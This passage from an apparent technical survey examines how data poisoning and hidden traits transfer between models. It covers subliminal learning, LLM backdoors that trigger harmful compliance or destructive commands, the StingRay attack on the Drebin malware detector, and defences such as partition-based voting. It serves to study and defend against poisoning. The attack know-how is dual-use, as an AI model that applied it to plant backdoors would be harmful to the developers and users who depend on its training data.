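A squared length can't be negative, so the student never takes a first step away from the teacher.

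For example, suppose the models have two parameters and one output, with $J=(2,1)$ and $d=(0.1,0.2)$. The step $d$ raises the teacher's output by 0.4. With $\eta=1$, the student's step is $0.4\times(2,1)=(0.8,0.4)$, and its inner product with $d$ is $0.08+0.08=0.16$, the square of 0.4.

If the teacher acquired the trait through one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on some loss $A$, then $d=-\alpha\nabla A$. The student's first step then changes $A$ by about $-(\eta/\alpha)\lVert Jd\rVert^2$, so the student moves towards the trait, or at least not away from it.

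But the squared length can be zero. With $J=(2,-1)$, the teacher's step leaves the output unchanged, so the student learns nothing from it. Zhang and Chen came close to this case in an experiment with a poisoned teacher. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then made the teacher by training it further with the labels of trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the clean network and copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Convolutional students inherited essentially none of the swap. Narrow, fully connected students swapped the two kinds of clothing about 41% as often as their teachers, and wider ones inherited less. A shared start therefore doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer, because the teacher's change must also affect the outputs the student copies.

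The proof also covers only the first training step, and only if the teacher has not moved far from its starting parameters. Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to read digits using ten of its 13 outputs. The student started from the same random parameters and learned to copy only the other three outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on one.

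The gradients for copying the teacher and for reading digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But their inner product was positive on 78% of the steps, and these small gains added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, while the student copied the three outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that this slight alignment caused the transfer, at least in a small network.

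### Where the argument stops

Now suppose that the student starts from different parameters and has its own Jacobian $K$. Its first step is

$$s' = \eta\,K^{\top}\,(Jd + r)$$

where $r$ is the difference between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired the trait. Copying the teacher now also means learning everything else about how it writes, and most of that has nothing to do with the trait. Even if we ignore $r$, the inner product with the teacher's step becomes

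$$d\cdot s' = \eta\,(Kd)\cdot(Jd)$$

This is no longer a square and can be negative. If $K=(1,-1)$ in the example above, the student's step is $(0.4,-0.4)$, and its inner product with $d$ is $-0.04$.

A negative inner product doesn't show that the student is moving away from the trait, though. The same parameter can do different jobs in two networks, and networks of different sizes don't have matching parameters at all. It makes more sense to compare outputs. Let $e$ be the direction in which the student's own parameters would have to move to acquire the trait most quickly. The part of the student's step that comes from the teacher's trait then lowers the student's trait loss by about

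$$\eta\,(Ke)\cdot(Jd)$$

Here $Jd$ is how the trait changes the teacher's outputs, and $Ke$ is how it would change the student's. If the changes are similar, the trait can pass from teacher to student, even when the models have different designs. For instance, if a preference for owls makes both models write the number 7 slightly more often, a student that learns to write more 7s may also shift towards preferring owls. Starting from the same initial weights guarantees this similarity near those weights, but two models could also acquire it by learning from similar text.

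The theorem therefore gives a sufficient condition under its assumptions, not a necessary one. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a related guarantee in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, which also depends on the teacher and student starting with identical Jacobians. In their digit experiments, transfer required a shared start. For students from a different model, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) treats the ability to recognise the signal as a separate empirical question.

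*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a shared start is required. On this view, the teacher acts much like a random network when it produces the data, so the link between a trait and a pattern of numbers is specific to that network and should not be expected in another model. This explains why the effect is weak across models, but it also predicts that careful tests will find no effect at all.

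### Tests with different starting parameters

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this prediction on two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They varied the random starting parameters, the order of the training data, the training text, and the model's size and architecture. Teacher models with a preference for a particular animal generated number sequences, which were used to train student models. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

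The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. For those successful runs, the other columns give the increase in probability over the matching control, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
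| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different start, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different start and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

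Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so it does not require the same starting parameters or the same architecture. But it was usually weak, and the medians overstate the typical effect because they exclude unsuccessful runs. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

The importance of the random initialization differed between the two families. In Pythia, models with the same initialization but a different data order did better than models with the same data order but a different initialization. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the initialization. In both families, using the same finished model helped far more than sharing any one part of its training.

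Starting from identical parameters does not ensure strong transfer. Tang and colleagues took Pythia models from various points in their original training and used each as both teacher and student. Transfer was weak at the earlier points and rose sharply later, even though the early teachers had already acquired a near-perfect preference for the animal. Transfer must therefore also depend on something else that the models learn from text.

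Some models were also better teachers than students. One Pythia model taken from partway through training passed its preference on to later versions more strongly than to itself, and it learned little from any teacher. Across 13 sets of tests, multiplying a teacher score by a student score explained about 95–98% of the variation, after a correction for how close the two models were in training. The strength of transfer therefore depends heavily on each model's separate traits as well as on how similar the two are. A symmetric measure such as the cosine between two gradients can't capture this asymmetry between teaching and learning, or the asymmetric results for Muñoz-González and colleagues' classifiers.

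Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies, students from the teacher's own model still showed 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A student can learn the frequencies without learning the order of the numbers, much as an image classifier can learn a shortcut pattern. Earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models seems to depend more on the sequence.

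Students learned preferences more consistently across models when they trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The preference carried over in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. However, these probabilities can reveal the animal directly, because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where it wouldn't write it. In one test with a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers excluded animal names from the training loss. Also, a poisoning attacker who supplies only text doesn't give the victim these probabilities.

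### Preferences that cross model families

Draganov and colleagues found that a preference planted through training data also appeared, with varying strength, in students from other model families. Together with the results for Pythia and OLMo, this shows that transfer does not always require a shared origin. A shared origin still helps considerably when the data consists only of numbers, as the gap between the Qwen and Llama students shows.

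The kind of data probably explains part of the difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a 2026 finding that influence transfers between different models more readily through natural language than through numbers. In terms of the formula above, models trained on similar text are likely to form many of the same associations between words and ideas, so a trait may change their writing in similar ways. A preference for owls is less likely to have a similar effect on the lists of numbers they generate.

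Image attacks differ in a similar way. Bullseye Polytope lost most of its success when the victim's feature extractor had different parameters, while simple backdoor triggers depend much less on such details. A shared origin should therefore matter most when a poison's effect depends on associations specific to one model.

### Poison sets chosen on one model

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, tested whether carefully choosing poisoned examples for one language model also makes attacks on other models more effective. They studied backdoors that made a fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack success rate on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used.

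The researchers then took ten sets chosen on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and fine-tuned nine other models on each set, without reselecting the sets for each model. Five were other Llama models, and the rest were Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B and Yi-1.5-9B. For each victim model, they compared the best chosen set with the best random set by measuring the model's loss on the unwanted response when the trigger was present, where a lower loss means a stronger backdoor.

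| Behaviour | Victims on which the chosen set did better | Largest gain from choosing | Largest loss from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 6 of 9 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Outputting a command | 4 of 9 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 6 of 9 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

This is weak evidence of transfer. If chosen and random sets were equally good, the chosen set would still do better on at least six of nine victims about a quarter of the time. The comparison also picks the best of ten sets separately for each victim, which an attacker could do only after seeing the results on that victim. When the researchers averaged each set's loss over all nine victims, the best chosen set did better than the best random one for all three behaviours, but for the command the difference was only about 1%.

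The advantage of choosing a set on a surrogate failed to transfer most strikingly on Mistral-7B, where the best random set reduced the loss for the command to 0.006, compared with 0.44 for the best chosen set. At a loss of 0.006, the model gave the command a very high probability, so the backdoor worked well even with a random set.

A victim model's family did not reliably predict how it would respond. Muhamed and colleagues gave the same ten random sets to different models and compared the models' rankings of them. Some pairs from different families, such as Mistral and Qwen3, agreed more closely than some pairs of Llama models.

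They also chose sets using gradient-based estimates of how much each example would help the attack. They calculated these estimates on each of ten models and tried every resulting set on every model. The best set for attacking a model never came from estimates calculated on that model. With nine other sources for each victim, this would often happen by chance, but a method that benefited strongly from knowing the victim should have produced the best set sometimes. As with the white-box results of Demontis and colleagues, full access to the victim doesn't help much if the attacker's method uses it poorly.

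### A fixed number of documents at every model size

A backdoor attack can work on many language models without a surrogate model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

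The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poison's share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. Large models are therefore easier to poison than they would be if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, because the required number of documents stays about the same as the data grows.

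In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, teaching it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in training, though further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers got similar results after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and they repeated some of these tests on GPT-3.5-turbo.

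These results show how widely one kind of poison works, but they don't measure how well poison crafted on one model transfers to another. Souly and colleagues did not use a surrogate model to craft their documents, so the poison had no crafting advantage to lose on other models. Their documents are closer to the random poison in earlier comparisons. They work at every model size because each model can learn the link between the trigger and the response from the documents.

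The attack's success at four model sizes is therefore not evidence that small models make good surrogates for large ones. To test that, researchers would have to optimise poisoned documents on the 600-million-parameter model, train the 13-billion-parameter model on them, and compare the result with training on the same number of ordinary poisoned documents. If 250 ordinary documents succeed almost every time, the test would need fewer documents, or a behaviour that is harder to implant, for any improvement to be visible.

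### The models in these tests

The evidence on language models comes mostly from small or older ones. Souly and colleagues trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the nine victim models in Muhamed and colleagues' study had between 1 and 13 billion. Muhamed and colleagues also attacked Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model with a trillion parameters, but they chose the poison using that same model, so this attack did not test transfer.

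Draganov and colleagues included some newer students. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, then added Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the three added models, success ranged from 6% to 96% depending on the model and the preference, compared with 0% after training on clean data. Gemma-4-12B, the newest, had the lowest rate for one preference (6%) but 38% for the other, so these tests don't clearly show that newer models are more resistant. GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the most recent large commercial model attacked in any of these transfer tests.

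## What an attacker without access can and cannot count on

A "black-box" attacker lacks the victim model's parameters, but may know almost everything else about it or almost nothing. One attacker might have the victim's architecture and training data, while another can only guess which measurements the model uses. Listing what each attacker doesn't know and can't change helps in judging their chances of success.

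### Features, algorithm, instances and leverage

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a list with four entries, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features are the measurements that the victim model takes of each input. The attacker may know only some of them.
- The algorithm includes the learning method, its settings and the model's parameters.
- Instances are the training examples. The attacker may have all of them, a part of them, or only similar ones.
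- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change.

Nobody knows the victim model's final parameters when the attacker makes the poison, but the attacker may well know its starting parameters if the developer fine-tunes a public network. Knowing the starting parameters can matter more than knowing the architecture, as it did for the Bullseye Polytope attack.

Real systems are often open in some respects and closed in others. Suciu's slides for *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* use Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, as an example. An attacker can download Drebin's data set and guess that it uses a linear support vector machine, but doesn't know the parameters. Some of its features come from analysing program code, and the attacker may not know them or be able to change them easily. A commercial detector might have a publicly known architecture but train on private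 data from customers' computers.

### The attack and three ways to count its successes

To measure how much each gap in knowledge matters, Suciu and colleagues built a targeted, clean-label attack called StingRay. It takes training examples that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants, then copies some of the target's features into them. For instance, an attacker who wants Drebin to accept a malicious app adds some of that app's permissions to harmless apps. Drebin trains on these apps and learns to treat the permissions as signs of a harmless app.

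The attack works only if the altered apps keep their harmless label. To check this, the researchers built real apps and sent them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal still rated 11,847 of the original apps as harmless, and it gave the same rating to 89% of the altered versions of these apps.

The attacker first tries each attack on a surrogate and launches it only if it works there. This gives three success rates, each a share of all attempts:

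- The perceived rate counts attacks that work on the surrogate.
- The actual rate counts attacks that work on the surrogate and then also on the victim.
- The potential rate counts attacks that would work on the victim if the attacker launched every one.

Suppose an attacker prepares 100 attacks and 80 work on the surrogate. The attacker launches those 80, and 30 work on the victim. Of the 20 abandoned attacks, 5 would have worked on the victim. The perceived success rate is then 80%, the actual rate 30% and the potential rate 35%.

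The table gives the results in percent for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for Drebin.

| System | What the attacker lacked | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| Images | 34% of the pixels | 84 | 71 | 74 |
| Images | 61% of the pixels | 87 | 63 | 67 |
| Images | The architecture (surrogate with one layer fewer) | 83 | 65 | 68 |
| Images | The architecture (surrogate with narrower layers) | 75 | 67 | 72 |
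| Images | 30% of the training images | 73 | 68 | 76 |
| Malware | Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Malware | 40% of the features | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| Malware | 80% of the features | 79 | 3 | 5 |
| Malware | The training algorithm | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| Malware | The algorithm's settings | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| Malware | 90% of the training apps | 69 | 27 | 27 |
| Malware | Control over about 60% of the features | 32 | 32 | 32 |

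(The paper describes the pixel figures as 39% and 66% hidden. But the researchers removed a frame six or three pixels wide, which leaves 39% or 66% of a CIFAR-10 image visible.)

Even when the attacker has full knowledge, the three rates for images differ. The training software was not fully repeatable, so two runs with the same data and settings could end with different parameters.

### What the image test shows about architecture

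Hiding the image classifier's architecture barely protected it. The attack succeeded 65% or 67% of the time when the attacker had the wrong architecture, and 70% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. The researchers made 100 attacks in each experiment, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The surrogates' architectures were also similar to the victim's. One had one fewer hidden layer, and the other had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers. The test shows that a slightly wrong guess about the architecture does little to weaken the attack, but it doesn't cover a badly wrong guess. Gradient matching, for instance, lost most of its success when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim was a VGG11.

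StingRay's attacker also had unusual control over training. The researchers first trained the victim on clean images, then updated it with batches of 32 images, 4 to 32 of which were poisoned. NIST notes that StingRay requires controlling a large fraction of the training set. An attacker with that much control may not need a very accurate surrogate.

Evasion attacks in the same paper were much more sensitive to the architecture than poisoning attacks. On handwritten digits, an older evasion method succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge and 10–20% of the time when the architecture was changed in similar ways. When the attacker could not see a frame around the digit, it succeeded 3–7% of the time. The data sets differed, and only the poisoning attacker could change the victim's training, so this comparison doesn't show that poisoning generally transfers better than evasion.

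### Why hidden features stopped the malware attack

For Drebin, missing features were the biggest obstacle. The attack's actual success rate was 50% with full knowledge, 12% when the attacker lacked 40% of the features, and 3% when they lacked 80%. With 1,717 attacks in each experiment, chance can't explain these drops.

Features the attacker doesn't know about can stop an attack. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's suspicious features, subtracts 2 and blocks the app if the result is positive. A malicious app has five such features with a weight of 1 each, so its score is 3. The attacker knows only two of the five and uses a surrogate that subtracts 1, so the app's score there is 2 − 1 = 1. Poison that lowers both known weights to 0 brings the surrogate's score down to −1, so the attack seems to work. But in the victim model, the other three features still add 3, so the app's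 score is 3 − 2 = 1 and the detector blocks it.

An attacker who tested only on the surrogate would also have greatly overestimated how often the attacks worked on the victim. With 40% of the features missing, 77% of attacks worked on the surrogate, but only about one in six of those worked on the victim. With 80% missing, that share fell to about one in 26.

The surrogate can also make an attacker too cautious. When the attacker didn't know the settings of Drebin's algorithm, 48% of attacks would have worked on the victim, almost as many as with full knowledge, but the attacker abandoned some of these and only 35% succeeded. The surrogate was more strongly regularised than the victim, which probably made it harder to poison. Matching the victim's regularisation would help the attacker choose which attacks to launch and craft better poison.

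The results for images were different because the attacker lost only the edges, which Suciu and colleagues suggest reveal less about the object in a photograph. A developer who wants to rely on hidden features should therefore hide ones that affect the model's decision.

### When the average success rate is the wrong number

The lower an attack's success rate, the more it matters whether the attacker can tolerate failure. Katzir and Elovici argue that average transfer rates exaggerate the threat from evasion attacks for this reason. In their example, a traveller disguises themselves to get past an airport's face recognition system. The disguise works on a surrogate model and has an 80% chance of working at the airport. A traveller who can't risk being caught would still stay away because of the 20% chance of detection. Spies have a similar problem if a failed attack could reveal their identity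 or methods.

Their experiments gave the attacker as much knowledge as possible short of the victim's parameters. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims with the same architecture, algorithm and data, so the networks differed only in their random starting parameters. On CIFAR-10, they altered 100 images in 100 ways each. On average, an altered image fooled 36% of the victims, and 23% of the victims gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

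They also trained a second surrogate in the same way and repeated the attack with the same settings. For each altered image and victim, they checked whether the attacks made on the two surrogates had the same result. The results matched 80% of the time, but mostly because many images fooled no victim with either surrogate. Without those images, the results matched only 27% of the time. An attack's result can thus change even when the surrogates differ only in their random start.

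Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a particular attack will transfer is practically impossible. That is too strong, partly because their method placed each image just past the surrogate's boundary, where small differences between models matter most. Larger changes might have transferred more reliably. Transfer was also somewhat predictable in their results on handwritten digits, where the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.18 over all altered digits but averaged only 0.02 among different alterations of the same digit. An attacker free to choose the digit could train some test victims and pick a digit with a high transfer rate. However, very few digits had a rate of 80% or more, so the attacker would seldom get close to certainty.

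The argument applies to poisoning when the attacker cares about a single victim, such as one bank's fraud detector. The attacker may have to wait months for the bank to retrain its model, and can't test the poison on that model beforehand. Even with a good estimate of the average success rate, the attacker can't reliably predict the result for one victim. In *MetaPoison*, each set of poison for the bird fooled only about half of its victims.

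### Fifty victims of the same poison

Poison posted on the web can reach many developers at once, and the attacker may be satisfied if it works on any of them. Failed attempts may also carry little risk, because a developer whose model works normally has no obvious reason to look for poison. This attacker can accept a success rate that would deter the airport traveller.

How useful a low rate is depends on whether the victims fail together. Suppose poison has a 20% chance of working on each of 50 victims. On average it works on 10, whether or not the outcomes are linked. If they are independent, the chance that it works on at least one is

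$$1 - 0.8^{50} \approx 99.999\%$$

If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, either all 50 victims fail or none do, so the chance is 20%. The table also shows two intermediate cases, where the victims form equal-sized groups that succeed or fail together.

| How the outcomes are linked | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 99.999% | Practically zero |
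| Ten groups of 5 | 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |
| Two groups of 25 | 10 | 36% | 4% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10 | 20% | 20% |

An attacker who needs only one success would prefer victims whose outcomes are independent, because under perfect correlation the attack has an 80% chance of failing against all of them. But perfect correlation is also the worst case for anyone worried about many systems failing on the same day, because an attack that succeeds against one victim succeeds against all. Each company faces the same 20% risk in every row, so it has little reason to notice how correlated the outcomes are.

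The outcomes for real victims are probably somewhere between independent and fully correlated. Random starting parameters make them more independent, as the results for the single bird suggest. Sharing a target example makes them more correlated, because some target examples are much easier to attack than others. Products built on one pretrained model also share many features, and a shared base model can help a trait pass from one language model to another.

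The results for Bullseye Polytope can illustrate the effect of a shared base. Suppose 50 products use the same frozen feature extractor, and the attacker has a 2 in 15 chance of choosing it as the surrogate. The attack works on each product 85% of the time if the choice is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The average success rate is again 20%:

$$\tfrac{2}{15}\times 0.85 + \tfrac{13}{15}\times 0.10 = 0.20$$

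The attack has a 13% chance of working on about 42 of the products and an 87% chance of working on about 5. If the products' outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is still above 99%. A shared base can therefore make mass failure far more likely even if the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated.

Now suppose the products use several extractors, and 2 in 15 of the products use whichever one the attacker chooses. The average is still 10 failures, but it becomes extremely unlikely that more than 40 products fail. Variety spreads the risk in this example without lowering the average. In practice it may lower the average too, because an attacker can easily guess that many products use the most popular public model.

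### What developers gain from secrecy

These results give developers little reason to rely on keeping an architecture secret. Many developers choose from the same public designs, and an attacker can use several surrogates to cover the likely ones. Keeping a network's parameters private can help more, but only if the developer didn't start from a network the attacker can download.

Keeping features secret protected the malware detector better than any other kind of secrecy tested. Security companies already do this. But Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to change a secret feature indirectly without knowing about it, or find a substitute for it. An image classifier that works directly on pixels has few input features to hide.

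Keeping the training data secret gave the malware detector some protection. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training apps, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 27%. When the attacker had none of them but trained on 43,865 similar apps, the rate was 29%. On images, the attacker's lack of training data made little difference.

Limiting what an attacker can change also helps when the attacker knows everything about the system. Suciu and colleagues tested this on a system that uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities hackers will exploit. An attacker could post misleading tweets but couldn't edit the databases, and the StingRay attack succeeded only 6% of the time. Against a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, the attack succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence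 fewer features. A developer can make poisoning harder by drawing features from separate sources, so that an attacker who controls one source can't change the rest.

### Using models with different boundaries

Another defence is to compare models that make decisions in different ways. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, apply this idea to evasion by adding a second classifier to detect attacks on the first. In one version, they train the second classifier on images that have been cut into blocks and shuffled. Its gradients then differ from the first classifier's, so a change that fools one is less likely to cause the same mistake in the other. They cite earlier work in which an attacker defeated a group of weak defences by attacking all the models at once, and they test their own defence against an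 attacker who knows both models.

The second model has an additional weakness against poisoning because it usually trains on the same poisoned data. Comparing the two models can reveal some poisons but not others. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the poisoned decision tree and perceptron often disagreed about new photographs, so comparing them would reveal a problem. But both classified every photograph with the cat pattern as "cat", so comparing them would not reveal that backdoor.

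Poison crafted on one surrogate can be less effective against models with different architectures, but an attacker can prepare for this by using surrogates with several architectures. Training the models on separate data protects them better, because one poisoned example then can't influence them all.

### Ten poisoned examples against a lead of 21 votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses separate training data as a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training set into $k$ parts and trains a separate model on each. Each input then gets the label predicted by the most models.

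A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by $k$. An added example therefore enters one part without moving any other example, so it can change only one model.

Suppose there are 100 models. For one street sign, 55 vote "stop", 34 vote "speed limit" and 11 vote for other labels, so "stop" leads by 21 votes. An attacker adds ten poisoned examples. In the worst case, each lands in a different model's training data and changes that model's vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by 2. After ten changes, "stop" still wins by 45 votes to 44. An eleventh poisoned example could give "speed limit" the win by 45 votes to 44.

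If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number of added examples that the vote is certain to withstand is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the formula first subtracts 1 from the lead. With a lead of 21, the answer is 10 either way.)

This limit holds whatever the attacker knows and whether or not the poison transfers, because the proof already assumes that each poisoned example lands where it does the most harm and gives the attacker complete control of one vote. An attacker who has every model's parameters can't do better than that, and one with a poor surrogate will usually do worse.

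Removing an example also affects only one model. Altering one counts as a removal and an addition, and can affect two models, because the altered version may belong in a different part. A lead of 21 is therefore guaranteed to withstand only five altered examples. This matters for attacks such as gradient matching, which alter images already in the training set.

Models that receive no poison must come out exactly as they would have without the attack, or their votes might change by chance. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random numbers used by that part's model.

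The developer can use the guarantee without a clean copy of the data. If the vote on the actual training set has a lead of 21, removing any ten added examples would leave the answer unchanged. So if the data contains at most ten poisoned examples, they did not determine the answer. The developer still has to estimate how many it might contain.

### How much protection the vote gives

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, even with more than 500 images added to the training set. The figure was 20 for a set of German traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10. Nine images are about 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set, while many of the attacks described earlier used 500 images, or 1%. The vote may still stop some of those attacks, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

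Dividing the data into more parts produces more votes, but each model trains on less data and is usually less accurate. This helps explain the better results on digits, which a model can learn to recognize from relatively few examples.

A second version of the defence protects only against wrong labels. Each model trains on all the images but sees the labels for only its own part. This version could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 600 changed labels on the digits and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks, because an attacker who alters an image could influence every model.

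A shared pretrained network creates the same problem. If a developer fine-tunes the network separately on each part of the data, each poisoned example added to the fine-tuning data can still affect only one vote. But poison in the pretraining data may affect every vote, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Limiting how much poison gets in

Because the guarantee covers a fixed number of examples, it works best when the developer limits how many an attacker can add. NIST recommends access controls, data validation, and records that show where data came from and can reveal later changes. If a developer accepts at most ten examples from each source, a lead of 21 votes will withstand any one malicious source that adds examples. An attacker could still pose as several sources, so the developer needs a way to verify each source's identity.

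Filtering out individual harmful examples is less reliable. A filter called RONI tests each training example and rejects it if it noticeably lowers the model's accuracy. Suciu and colleagues tried it on 97 successful attacks against Drebin, and it stopped none. A version that also knew which target example the model had misclassified corrected 15%. StingRay's poisoned apps each do little harm, so a filter that examines them one at a time has little to detect.

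### What a claim of black-box poisoning should disclose

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts attackers into white-box, gray-box and black-box. White-box attackers may know about the developer's defences, and black-box attackers may be able to send inputs to the system and see its answers. For the gray-box cases in between, NIST cites Suciu and colleagues.

NIST lists an attacker's abilities separately from their knowledge. The abilities include control over training data, labels, test inputs, and the model or its source code. This is more precise than "black-box" alone, but "gray-box" still covers very different attackers. Of three gray-box attackers in the Drebin tests, the one who lacked the training algorithm succeeded 33% of the time, the one who lacked 90% of the training apps 27%, and the one who lacked 80% of the features 3%.

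Deciding which of these attackers is most realistic is largely a matter of judgement. NIST reports that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets used to train models. That is evidence that attackers have the opportunity, but it doesn't show how often they use it or how much they know about their victims. Katzir and Elovici claim that real attackers fear failure, but they support this with plausible examples rather than records of attacks.

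A paper that claims successful black-box poisoning should therefore state its assumptions in enough detail for readers to compare them with their own systems:

- which of the victim's features the attacker knew, and which they could change
- whether the attacker knew the architecture, algorithm and training settings, and how closely the surrogates matched them
- how much of the victim's training data the attacker had, including any data used for pretraining
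- whether the surrogate and the victim shared starting parameters
- how many examples the attacker added or altered, and who chose the labels
- whether the success rate counts every attempt or only those that first worked on a surrogate
- how many victims trained on the same poison, and whether they failed together

The AutoML tests, for example, were black-box in the usual sense, yet the attacker knew the images on which the service trained its models.
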